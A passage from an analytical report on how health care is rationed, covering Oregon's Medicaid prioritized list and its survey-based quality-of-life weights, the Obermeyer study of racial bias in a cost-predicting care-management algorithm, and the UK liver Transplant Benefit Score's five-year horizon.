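Each line of the list was a condition-treatment pair, such as appendicitis and removal of the appendix. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which analyzed technical questions for Congress, described the method in detail in its *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992). Terdal (2024) put that evaluation before Oregon's legislators again in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*.

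The commission wanted a figure for each treatment's net benefit, meaning how much it improves the average patient's quality of life. Fifty volunteer groups of doctors and other practitioners estimated how patients would be doing after five years, with the treatment and without it. They divided the patients among death, perfect health and up to three states of ill health, which they described using a fixed set of symptoms and limitations. The formula was:

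Net benefit = Σ P(state | treated) × Q(state) − Σ P(state | untreated) × Q(state)

Q is the quality of life in a health state, with 0 for death and 1 for perfect health. In QALY terms, it is a health-state weight. For states in between, Q is 1 plus the negative weights for the patient's symptoms and limitations. Wearing glasses, for instance, had a weight of −0.055, so Q was 0.945.

The OTA's evaluation works through an operation for children with chronic ear infections:

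| State after five years | Q | Share of untreated patients | Share of treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Limited recreation, and trouble learning or remembering | 1 − 0.062 − 0.367 = 0.571 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 1 − 0.217 = 0.783 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Perfect health | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| **Average quality of life** | | **0.721** | **0.962** |

The net benefit is 0.962 − 0.721 = 0.241. The shares in the table are estimates of fact, although the doctors' groups often had no clinical studies to draw on and did not all work in the same way. The values of Q are judgments about how bad each state is.

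Those judgments came from a telephone survey. In early 1990, interviewers made about 4,500 calls to random numbers and completed 1,001 interviews. Respondents rated 6 limitations and 23 symptoms on a scale from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health), imagining that each one was permanent. They also rated a "best" state with no health problems. For each symptom, the commission took the difference between its score and the best state's score, divided it by 100, and averaged the results. Someone who gave the best state 90 and "trouble talking" 72 contributed a weight of −0.18.

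The commission did not always accept the public's answers. The survey produced a weight of −0.123 for having to take prescribed medicine or follow a prescribed diet, but the commissioners set it to zero. They did not think having to do so was a serious problem, and they worried about counting the same illness twice.

### From the first list to 709 pairs

For its first list, released in May 1990, the commission ranked treatments by their cost per year of full health gained, from lowest to highest. To calculate this, it multiplied each treatment's net benefit by the number of years the benefit would last, then divided the treatment's cost by the result. The ear operation cost $1,500 and had a net benefit of 0.241 that lasted 69 years, so its cost per year of full health was 1,500 / (0.241 × 69), or about $90.

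This formula can rank minor treatments equally with lifesaving ones. Suppose a $50 cream improves quality of life by 0.01 for ten years, and a $10,000 operation saves a patient from certain death and gives them 20 healthy years. Each costs $500 per year of full health, so they rank equally. That makes sense if the aim is to get the most health from a budget, but few people would consider the two treatments equally important. The commission found its first list unsatisfactory and abandoned it.

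For the second list, the commissioners sorted the pairs into 17 categories and ranked the categories by discussion, drawing on what they had heard at the meetings. They put treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery at the top, followed by maternity care, and then treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. Within each category, they ranked the pairs by net benefit, and cost now had little effect. Finally, they went through the list line by line and moved pairs that seemed misplaced.

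The finished list, which went to the legislature in May 1991, had 709 pairs of conditions and treatments. Treatment for pneumonia was first, and life support for babies born without most of the brain was last. The commission recommended covering everything down to line 640. The legislature paid for the first 587, which left 122 uncovered.

### How the order of the questions affected the wheelchair weights

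The survey's heaviest weight, −0.560, was for having to be in bed or in a wheelchair controlled by someone else. Using a walker or a wheelchair under one's own control had a weight of −0.373. Oregon adapted its questions from the Quality of Well-Being scale, which Robert Kaplan and colleagues developed from interviews in San Diego in the 1970s. Kaplan's weights for the matching items were only −0.077 and −0.060.

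In an appendix to its evaluation, *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992), the OTA traces a possible cause of this difference to the order of the questions. Interviewers began with a person who had four problems at once and then took the problems away one at a time. The commission calculated most of the weights by subtracting one answer from the next:

| Problems in the question | Weight calculated from the answer |
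|---|---|
| Wheelchair controlled by someone else, help with eating, hospital stay, losses of consciousness | Losses of consciousness: −0.114 |
| Wheelchair controlled by someone else, help with eating, hospital stay | Hospital stay: −0.049 |
| Wheelchair controlled by someone else, help with eating | Help with eating or using the bathroom: −0.106 |
| Wheelchair controlled by someone else | Wheelchair: −0.560 |

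The weights in the top three rows show how much worse each problem makes life for someone who already has the problems below it. A wheelchair controlled by someone else was the last problem left, so the commission compared it with perfect health, and its weight covers the whole drop. As a result, it counted as about five times as bad as losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma. A separate series of questions ended with the walker or self-controlled wheelchair, which also received a large weight.

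The OTA did not test this explanation by asking the questions in another order, but the pattern supports it. Three of Oregon's weights were extremely different from Kaplan's. Two were for the wheelchair items, which Oregon scored against perfect health and weighted much more heavily. The third was for loss of consciousness, the only symptom Oregon scored by subtraction, and it was much lighter, at −0.114 compared with Kaplan's −0.407. If interviewers had asked about "help with eating" last, that item would probably have had the large weight and the wheelchair a small one.

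The two surveys also differed in what they asked people to rate. Kaplan's item for a self-controlled wheelchair also covered people who limped or had trouble with stairs, which would make it seem milder. His respondents rated limitations together with symptoms, so some of the burden of being paralyzed went into the symptom weight, and it is fairer to compare the sum of the symptom and wheelchair weights. For someone with a paralyzed leg who controls their own wheelchair, Q is 1 − 0.253 − 0.373 = 0.374 with Oregon's weights and 1 − 0.333 − 0.060 = 0.607 with Kaplan's. This gap is smaller than the wheelchair weights alone suggest, but still large.

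The error, if it was one, would not always have harmed disabled people, because a lower rating for life with a disability reduces the value of extending that life but raises the value of a cure. Saving the life of someone who will need a wheelchair controlled by another person has a net benefit of 0.440 with Oregon's weight and 0.923 with Kaplan's. But ending someone's need for that wheelchair has a net benefit of 0.560 with Oregon's weight and 0.077 with Kaplan's.

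The two surveys agreed fairly well on most other items. For 15 of the 27 weights that the OTA could compare, the two values were within 20% of each other. Pain while urinating or having a bowel movement, for example, received −0.299 in Oregon and −0.292 in California. This agreement is surprising because Oregon's respondents were supposed to imagine a permanent problem and Kaplan's a problem lasting one day. The OTA suspected that people in both states had ignored the instructions about duration and relied on their own experience.

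### Inconsistent answers

Of the 1,001 respondents, 38% gave at least one answer that contradicted another. Some rated having an ailment, such as ear pain, as better than having no ailments at all. Others scored a person with two limitations higher than a person with only one of them. The OTA thought respondents had forgotten their earlier scores, which interviewers did not repeat, or had lost track of the longer questions.

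Poor people, Medicaid recipients and members of racial and ethnic minorities were more likely to contradict themselves. Half of the respondents at or below the poverty level did so, compared with 37% of those with higher incomes. Dropping the inconsistent answers would have excluded a disproportionate number of the people the program was for, but keeping them meant using weights that partly reflected confusion about the questions. The commission kept them all, explaining that removing them made little difference to the weights and that it wanted a sample that represented the state.

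The commission's reasons hold up reasonably well. Most weights differed between consistent and inconsistent respondents by more than chance would explain, but the two groups ranked the problems in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.98. When the OTA corrected for the contradictions, 49 pairs moved by ten or more lines, but none crossed the cutoff at line 587. The correction also adjusted for people who had used only part of the 0-to-100 scale, whose ratings the commission's formula had shrunk. It made most weights heavier, including the wheelchair weights, which went from −0.373 to −0.447 and from −0.560 to −0.653, so careless answers do not explain why Oregon's wheelchair weights were so heavy.

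### Ratings from people who had experienced the condition

Interviewers also asked respondents whether they had ever had each problem. For 12 of the items, people who had had the problem gave significantly different ratings from everyone else, and in all 12 cases they rated it as less bad.

The average weight for needing a walker or a self-controlled wheelchair was −0.238 among the 78 people who had used one and −0.385 among the 922 who had not. The overall weight, −0.373, is close to the second figure because the second group was almost 12 times as large. Some of the 78 may have needed a wheelchair only for a few weeks after an injury, so their answers are an imperfect guide to what long-term wheelchair users think.

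The OTA recalculated the ranking using only the ratings of people with experience. Forty-five pairs, or 6% of the list, moved by ten lines or more. Three pairs gained coverage and three lost it. The recalculation ranked pairs only by category and net benefit, and did not include the commissioners' later adjustments by hand.

Using ratings from people who had experienced a condition usually moved treatments for it down the list. People who have used a wheelchair rate needing one as less bad than other people do, so a treatment that prevents that need has a smaller net benefit by their ratings.

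The OTA found something similar when it compared women's ratings with men's. Its example is dysmenorrhea (painful periods), which ranked at line 574, not far above the cutoff. Doctors had described the condition using two survey items, "drainage from your sexual organs and discomfort or pain" and trouble with sexual interest or performance. They estimated that 90% of untreated patients would have the first problem and 10% the second. With treatment, 20% would have the first, 5% the second, and 75% would be in perfect health.

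| | Women's weights | Men's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Drainage and pain | −0.307 | −0.351 |
| Sexual difficulty | −0.256 | −0.306 |
| Quality of life without treatment | 0.9 × 0.693 + 0.1 × 0.744 = 0.698 | 0.9 × 0.649 + 0.1 × 0.694 = 0.654 |
| Quality of life with treatment | 0.2 × 0.693 + 0.05 × 0.744 + 0.75 = 0.926 | 0.2 × 0.649 + 0.05 × 0.694 + 0.75 = 0.915 |
| **Net benefit** | **0.228** | **0.261** |

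Women rated both problems as less bad than men did, so treating a condition that only women have was worth less under women's ratings than under men's. Using women's weights moved the treatment ten lines down the list. Neither set of weights is clearly right. Women know more about period pain, but the survey did not ask about it, and respondents may have been thinking of an infection.

### The federal rejection of August 1992

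Oregon needed a federal waiver to depart from Medicaid's normal rules. On August 3, 1992, HHS (1992) refused the waiver until the state changed the list. HHS argued that Oregon had based the list in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less, which would conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA).

HHS objected mainly to the telephone survey, which it said "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". It cited research showing that people without a disability underrate the lives of those who have one, and noted that the OTA had found this bias in Oregon's data. The commission itself had reported that people who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than people who had not.

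According to HHS, Oregon's lawyers did not deny the bias but argued that it had a limited effect on the ranking. HHS replied with figures from Oregon's own statistical analysis. Replacing the survey's values with a constant 0.5 had moved more than 120 services by at least 30 places, more than 50 by at least 50 places, and one by 161. HHS concluded that unless Oregon paid for every service on the list every year, the survey would probably affect which conditions got treated.

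These figures show that the survey influenced the list, but not how much of that influence was bias. Giving every health problem the same value removes the public's prejudices about wheelchairs, but also its reasonable opinion that a bad burn is worse than needing glasses. The OTA used ratings from people with experience of the problems, which is a better test for bias, and found a smaller effect, although the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. HHS also counted how many places treatments moved, not whether their coverage changed, and a treatment could fall from line 100 to line 261 and still be covered.

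Net benefit had little effect on the final order, which is a stronger point in Oregon's favor. The OTA compared the list before and after the commissioners reviewed it line by line, and found that more than half of the pairs had moved by at least 25 lines and almost a quarter by at least 100. Thirty pairs gained coverage and 30 lost it, ten times as many changes as when the OTA used ratings from people with experience. The commission's staff had thought the review moved only about a quarter of the pairs.

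But the commissioners' judgment could also disadvantage disabled people. HHS objected that they had ranked the categories and adjusted the list according to values that included "quality of life" and "ability to function". The category for saving a life with full recovery ranked first, while the one for saving a life without full recovery ranked third, below maternity care. Treatment that would leave a patient with a disability could therefore rank lower before anyone consulted the survey. HHS told Oregon to redo the ranking without the survey or these values.

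HHS also questioned how the list ranked liver transplants for cirrhosis. Oregon would pay for a transplant at line 366, but not for one at line 690, where the list put transplants for cirrhosis caused by alcohol. HHS saw no medical reason for the difference and said it rested entirely on alcoholism, which HHS treated as a disability. HHS added that Oregon could still use neutral factors such as the cost of a procedure, citing the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Alexander v. Choate*.

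Oregon's governor, Barbara Roberts, replied in the *New York Times* that the plan would not apply to aged, blind and disabled people until 1993. The health secretary, Louis Sullivan, answered in a letter to the newspaper that this delay covered only people who received a particular federal benefit, and that the plan would have applied to others with disabilities immediately. Bodenheimer, who calls the legal grounds for the refusal "somewhat questionable", reports that some Oregonians suspected the plan was refused because President Bush did not want to be known as the "rationing president" during an election campaign.

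The OTA advised against using the survey's weights to set priorities, because of the inconsistent answers and the differences between groups. HHS had cited the OTA's evidence of bias in the survey, but three weeks after the refusal, the OTA concluded in a press advisory, *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992), that the list as a whole, with the line at 587, was "not irrational or discriminatory".

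Kaplan's research can be used to defend the scale that Oregon adapted. He and his colleagues found that people's scores rose with their own ratings of their health and fell as they had more chronic illnesses, symptoms and visits to the doctor. Other researchers found that people gave consistent ratings when they repeated the task a few days later, and that average ratings were similar across groups. These findings are good evidence that the scale can tell sick people from healthy ones, but weaker evidence that any particular weight is fair, since a scale that made every wheelchair user seem twice as badly off could still pass these tests. They also do not justify Oregon's wheelchair weights, which the state obtained differently and which were several times heavier than Kaplan's.

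### The list without the survey

Oregon dropped the survey and ranked the treatments again. Bodenheimer reports that the new method used the probability of death or disability with and without treatment, and that 85% of the items kept almost the same rank. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, on condition that Oregon change the ranking process further.

The list that took effect in February 1994 started from a computer ranking of treatments by cost and by how well they prevented death. The commissioners then adjusted about 75% of the lines by hand, according to the commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*. The list's stability may mean that the survey had never mattered much, or that the commissioners moved treatments back to the positions they already thought were right. Either way, somebody still had to judge which treatments mattered most after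 the biased numbers were removed.

By 1997 the plan had added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid, and Bodenheimer found few serious complaints about the list. One reason was that the cutoff for coverage stayed low on the list. The federal government had to approve any change, and when the legislature tried to move the cutoff from line 581 to line 574 in 1997, federal officials allowed a move only to line 578.

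Another reason was that patients could often get treatments below the line, so the published ranking was a poor guide to who got care. About 87% of patients belonged to managed-care plans, which received a fixed payment per member and could spend it on uncovered treatments. One plan approved a $75,000 treatment of unproven benefit for a nine-year-old with a brain tumor.

The commission later wrote more of its judgments into a formula. Its *prioritization methodology* adds up scores for a treatment's impact on healthy life, suffering and the wider population, and for the vulnerability of the people affected. It then multiplies the total by the treatment's effectiveness, the need for it and a weight for its category. The vulnerability points, which can raise the priority of a disadvantaged group, are as much a value judgment as the wheelchair weights were, but anyone can see them. The commissioners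 still made some changes by hand.

In 2024 Oregon's legislature passed Senate Bill 1508, which took effect on January 1, 2025. Terdal, a consumer advocate who had researched the issue for the National Council on Disability, supported the bill by sending legislators the 1992 letter from HHS. The Health Evidence Review Commission has maintained the list since 2011. *Changes to HERC statute*, by its director (Gingerich, 2024), explains that the law bars the commission from using QALYs and similar measures, and bars Oregon's Medicaid program from using them when it reviews requests for treatment. The law still allows studies in which patients report their own quality of life.

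Gingerich acknowledged that the list's ranking had used a concept similar to the QALY, and that QALYs can lower the score of anyone who won't return to perfect health. But he pointed to an analysis of the commission's recent work, in which QALYs had supported wider coverage in most cases. A ban may therefore remove some evidence that would have helped patients. His staff planned to black out QALY figures in research articles given to commissioners, and to set up an advisory panel with a majority of disabled members.

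### The end of the cutoff line

The federal government is ending the arrangement it approved in 1993. When it renewed Oregon's waiver in 2022, it said the part allowing the ranked list would end by January 1, 2027. In a letter to legislators, Oregon Health Authority (2026) reported that federal officials had confirmed the decision in January. From January 1, 2027, the state may not refuse a treatment because it ranks below the funding line, and it will have to cover the medically necessary services that federal law requires.

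Oregonians disagree about whether this is an improvement. Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update Project Workgroup Recommendations* (2025) records that a state workgroup voted on whether to keep the list if possible, with 6 members in favor, 2 against and 3 abstaining. All six votes in favor came from members representing managed-care or dental plans. The two votes against came from the members for Disability Rights Oregon and a legal aid organization, though both supported keeping the review commission's independence and its reliance on evidence.

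The Coalition for a Healthy Oregon (COHO), which wants to keep the list, sides with the majority. COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon's Prioritized List* (2025) reports members' complaints that state officials "appeared ignorant of how the system actually worked" and had not properly projected the effects of the change. Supporters can fairly point out that the list's rules are public and that the state's own plan preserves much of the commission's work.

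A bill to align state law with the federal decision failed in the 2026 legislative session, so the state health agency went ahead with its own rules. Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026) contains a draft plan dated April 15, when the list had 641 lines and the state funded 470 of them. Under the plan, the state will keep the list as a guide to which treatments are medically necessary for which conditions, but will no longer use a treatment's rank to decide whether to pay for it.

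Patients keep coverage for every treatment now above the line. They also gain coverage for the treatments below it that the commission judged medically necessary in a review it finished in 2025. The agency estimates that this added coverage will raise its payments to managed-care plans by about 0.7%.

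## A hospital algorithm that measured illness by its cost

Many American hospitals and insurers have judged how much help a patient needs by predicting how much the patient's care will cost, whereas Oregon's commissioners asked the public how bad each health problem was. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that one widely used algorithm of this kind gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, although it had no information about race.

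### The program and its score

The algorithm helped hospitals choose patients for high-risk care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so hospitals want to offer it to the patients who will benefit most. Because that is hard to predict, they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and try to predict who those patients will be.

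The developer trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending over the next year, because no database records future health needs, but insurance claims record costs, and sick people usually cost more. The inputs came from the previous year's claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. Predicting cost was normal in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries had compared the accuracy of ten leading algorithms at this task, including this one. The industry estimated that tools of this type were applied to about 200 million people a year in the United States.

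The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile. If patients scored above the 55th, the hospital asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

### Equal scores and unequal health

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. They compared each patient's score with their health and medical costs in the year the score was meant to predict.

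| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile of the score | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Medical costs, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Medical costs, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. According to laboratory tests and blood pressure readings, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

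The costs, however, were within 5% of each other. A score is calibrated if people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whatever their group. The algorithm was roughly calibrated for cost, so checking its scores against cost, the outcome it was trained to predict, would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

Both results were possible because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. The difference was still $1,144 after the researchers accounted for which illnesses people had. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency care and dialysis.

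Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine exactly why. They suggest that poorer patients may have more trouble getting transport or time off work, and that some doctors may treat Black patients differently. They also cite an experiment in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care.

### Why accurate cost predictions ranked equally sick people differently

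Suppose, for example, that a year's care costs $2,500 per chronic condition for White patients and $2,000 for Black patients, and that the program selects everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Cost next year | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patient A | 4 | $10,000 | yes |
| Black patient B | 4 | $8,000 | no |
| Black patient C | 5 | $10,000 | yes |

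An algorithm that predicts all three costs perfectly will select A and reject B, who is just as sick. It will give A and C the same score, although C is sicker. In general, if patients cost k dollars per condition, one with a predicted cost of R dollars has R/k conditions. When k is lower for one group, its members must be sicker to reach the same score. More accurate cost predictions cannot fix this, because the predictions are already correct.

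The algorithm can predict B's lower cost without data on race. If B saw fewer specialists than A last year for the same illnesses, B's claims will show lower spending, and B's care will probably cost less again this year. If the algorithm's only input were each patient's number of conditions, it would predict the same cost for A and B, perhaps $9,000. Its cost predictions would be less accurate, but it would rank the two patients equally.

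*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) tested this idea on data from the 2019 study. The researchers trained simple and complex models to predict cost, then checked how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. They concluded that when cost is the only available target, leaving out some inputs can make a model fairer and better at finding sick patients.

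### Retraining the algorithm on other targets

To test how much the target variable mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and leaving out race each time. The models differed only in whether they predicted total cost, avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest, among patients who were not in the training data.

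| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer could have defended any of them as accurate. But changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

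The value judgment was therefore in the choice of target. By ranking patients by cost, the algorithm rated an illness as serious to the extent that someone would pay to treat it, so an untreated illness could look mild. The algorithm could rank patients this way even if nobody believed that cost determined how serious an illness was.

The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients above the automatic threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%, a larger increase than the one in the table. The 46.5% comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the last patients exchanged were equally healthy. The simulation used the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could have known in advance. It also brought in only Black patients,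 although some White patients below the threshold may have been just as sick. The retrained model's 26.7% is a better guide to what a different target could achieve, and the fair comparison is with the new cost model's 14.1%.

### Whether cost is the right target for saving money

*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers may want to identify expensive patients to reduce total spending. If that is a program's purpose, its managers could say that they care about cost and that the algorithm predicted it correctly. Obermeyer and colleagues agree that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since these programs aim partly to save money.

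But a program can save only part of a patient's total cost. Care management mainly works by preventing emergencies, and it can increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is therefore a better target if the goal is to save money, and the table shows that using it would have raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 21.0%. Even avoidable cost includes some emergencies that care management could not have prevented.

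A more direct approach is to predict how much each patient would benefit from the program. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, who will cost a great deal but cannot yet use care management. Someone who has just started taking insulin may cost much less and benefit more.

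The study covered 9,266 adults on Medicaid in Washington State, all in the top 30% for predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. One group of clinics continued to contact patients in order of risk, while another switched to ranking them by how many visits the program would probably prevent. The switch led to about 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patients per month than ranking by risk, with similar effects across racial groups.

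The result is promising, but the clinics were not assigned at random. Several of the researchers also work for Waymark, the company that ran the program and earns money when visits fall. Earlier randomized trials of care management had mixed results, and some found little or no effect. The new ranking also included only patients the risk score had already placed in the top 30%, so an ill person who rarely goes to hospital could be excluded before anyone estimated how much the program would help them.

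People still disagree about what such a program is for. A program that exists only to save money has little reason to look for people who are sick but cost little, and enrolling them might increase its spending. But the stated goal of the algorithm in the 2019 study was to identify complex health needs. A hospital with that goal cannot defend the ranking by pointing out that the cost predictions were accurate.

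### Diagnoses also depend on access to care

Counting chronic conditions has a similar weakness to counting costs, because patients usually have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* adds that doctors record diagnosis codes mainly for billing and sometimes misclassify patients. Even blood pressure readings exist only for patients who came in. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide for health organizations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that their own measures of health are not free of bias.

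This objection does little to justify using cost as a target. If Black patients' illnesses were more likely to go undiagnosed, the true gap in health at the same score would be larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. Missed diagnoses are a more serious problem for the retrained model, which could still overlook people who have never been diagnosed.

*Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* (2026) found large gaps of this kind in the algorithms that states use to identify medically frail adults. The algorithms missed most adults with functional disabilities, and the gaps were worse for Black, Native American and rural patients. The paper recommends using a wider range of diagnoses, drawing on shared medical records and no longer requiring a doctor to certify frailty.

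The *Playbook* describes another way to find people without a diagnosis. A health organization wanted to help people with diabetes control their blood sugar, but many patients had never had the relevant test. The organization trained its model only on patients with test results, because a model trained on everyone would have treated missing results as normal. It then used the model to predict the risk for everyone else and planned to send home-testing kits to those at highest risk.

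Counting conditions also requires a judgment about severity. A simple count gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure. At the hospital in the 2019 study, thyroid disease was more common among White patients (9% against 5%), and heart failure was more common among Black patients (5% against 3%). Giving heart failure more weight could therefore change the racial makeup of the top group again. The retrained model is less biased than the cost model, but its target still depends on a choice of weights.

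### What the developer and regulators did

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned further improvements for a future version.

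The product was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. On October 25, 2019, New York's financial services and health departments told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. In a statement on the study's release, UnitedHealth said the researchers had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. This was true, but it did not answer the objection that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

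The company also said that the score was only one of several pieces of information, and that a doctor's knowledge of the patient was the most important. At the hospital in the 2019 study, doctors' decisions corrected little of the bias, if any. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have given 26.9%.

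An industry analyst told Fierce Healthcare that the study covered only one medical center's use of the tool. This limits the findings about doctors, but it is a weak objection to the findings about the score because the manufacturer's analysis was much larger. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) also found racial bias in models that used data from a nationally representative survey to predict high medical expenses.

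New York later issued broader guidance for insurers. Newsday reported that insurers must look for a less biased alternative if an AI system has a disproportionate impact on a demographic group. The guidance applies to decisions about whom to insure and what to charge, so it does not directly cover choosing patients for extra care.

### Later work on cost and similar targets

The *Playbook* lists other medical scores whose targets depend on how much care people receive. Emergency departments across the United States use the Emergency Severity Index to decide whom to see first. The index combines a nurse's judgment of urgency with how many resources the patient will probably use. Obermeyer and his coauthors worked with one hospital to list the critical conditions its doctors and nurses would not want to miss. They found that the index was much better at catching these conditions in White patients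 than in Black patients.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (November 2026), Modenesi, Chen and colleagues re-examined the care-management algorithm using artificial patient records that the 2019 team had released to imitate the confidential originals. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The prediction was almost exactly right on average, at 1.35 conditions compared with a true figure of 1.36. But it was too high for healthier patients and too low by 0.78 conditions for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who made up a third of the records.

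This group contained 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the White patients'. Part of the racial gap therefore arose because the score underestimated illness in very sick people of both races, and Black patients were more often very sick. Within the group, the score also underestimated Black patients' illnesses by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'.

Modenesi and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their target. Predicting the number of conditions instead of cost reduced the overall gap between Black and White patients from about 0.60 conditions to 0.13. The cost model also overestimated women's illnesses relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, a gap that did not appear in the model that predicted conditions. These results suggest that a cost target can misrank people by sex as well as race, but the records are artificial, so the figures may not hold for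 the original patients.

Models used to set payments still usually predict cost. Medicare, for example, pays insurers more for members it expects to cost more. In *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026) trained a new model for adjusting these payments, which also predicts one year's costs. The payments have to cover those costs, so the objection to using cost as a measure of illness does not apply in the same way.

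Even so, if a group has received too little care, payments based on an accurate prediction of its costs will give insurers too little money to provide more. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, tested a different remedy on data from 4.4 million people. They kept spending as the target but adjusted the predictions so that payments for minority racial and ethnic groups reached a level they considered fair. The adjusted payment system fit spending no worse overall, but they had to decide how much spending on each group would be fair, which past costs alone could not settle.

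## Survival scores for allocating livers and ventilators

Since 2018 the UK has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by how much longer a transplant should help them live. Survival measures what a patient stands to gain much better than the cost of their care does, so this approach avoids the main fault in the American care-management algorithm. But the designers of a survival score must choose how many years ahead to count, and that choice can move younger, older or disabled patients up or down the list.

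### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

Before 2018, a donated liver in the UK went first to the local transplant centre, which usually gave it to the sickest patient it would suit. That year, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation, introduced a national list for livers from donors who die of a brain injury, about half of the supply. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the aims as more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

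When a liver becomes available and no urgent or special case needs it, a computer gives most patients on the list a Transplant Benefit Score for that particular liver. The highest scorer gets the first offer. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of slides for hospital staff, the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient, including age and diagnosis, and 7 about the donor. Statistical models turn these into two survival curves, one with the transplant and one without, and the score is the area between them over five years:

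Transplant Benefit Score = ∫₀⁵ S_T(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_W(t) dt

S_T(t) is the probability that the patient is alive t years after receiving this liver, and S_W(t) is the same probability without a transplant. Each integral gives how many of the next five years the patient can expect to live. Someone who can expect 4.5 of those years with the liver and 1.5 without it scores 3 years, or about 1,100 days, the unit the real scores use.

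The developers said they used a five-year limit because five years of follow-up data were readily available and longer records were not, as quoted by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

An invented example with two patients shows what the limit does. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose doctors know exactly how long each will live.

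| | Patient aged 65 | Patient aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 1 | 3 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 12 | 35 |
| Score with a five-year horizon | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Score with a twenty-year horizon | 12 − 1 = 11 | 20 − 3 = 17 |

The younger patient would gain 32 years from the liver and the older one 11, but the five-year score ranks the older patient higher. It counts both as living the full five years after the operation, so the older patient comes first only because they would die sooner without it. Extending the five-year horizon would not change the order until it reached 14 years.

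The British Liver Trust describes the score slightly differently, as a patient's chance of being alive in five years with the transplant minus the chance without it. Under that version, these two patients would tie, because each would be alive at five years with the liver and dead without it.

### Evidence that the score favors older patients

Attia and colleagues tested the score in 2024 on the records of 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit, filling in typical values for the other details. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 and over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the older patients' liver disease was no more severe. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. The gap came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the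 younger.

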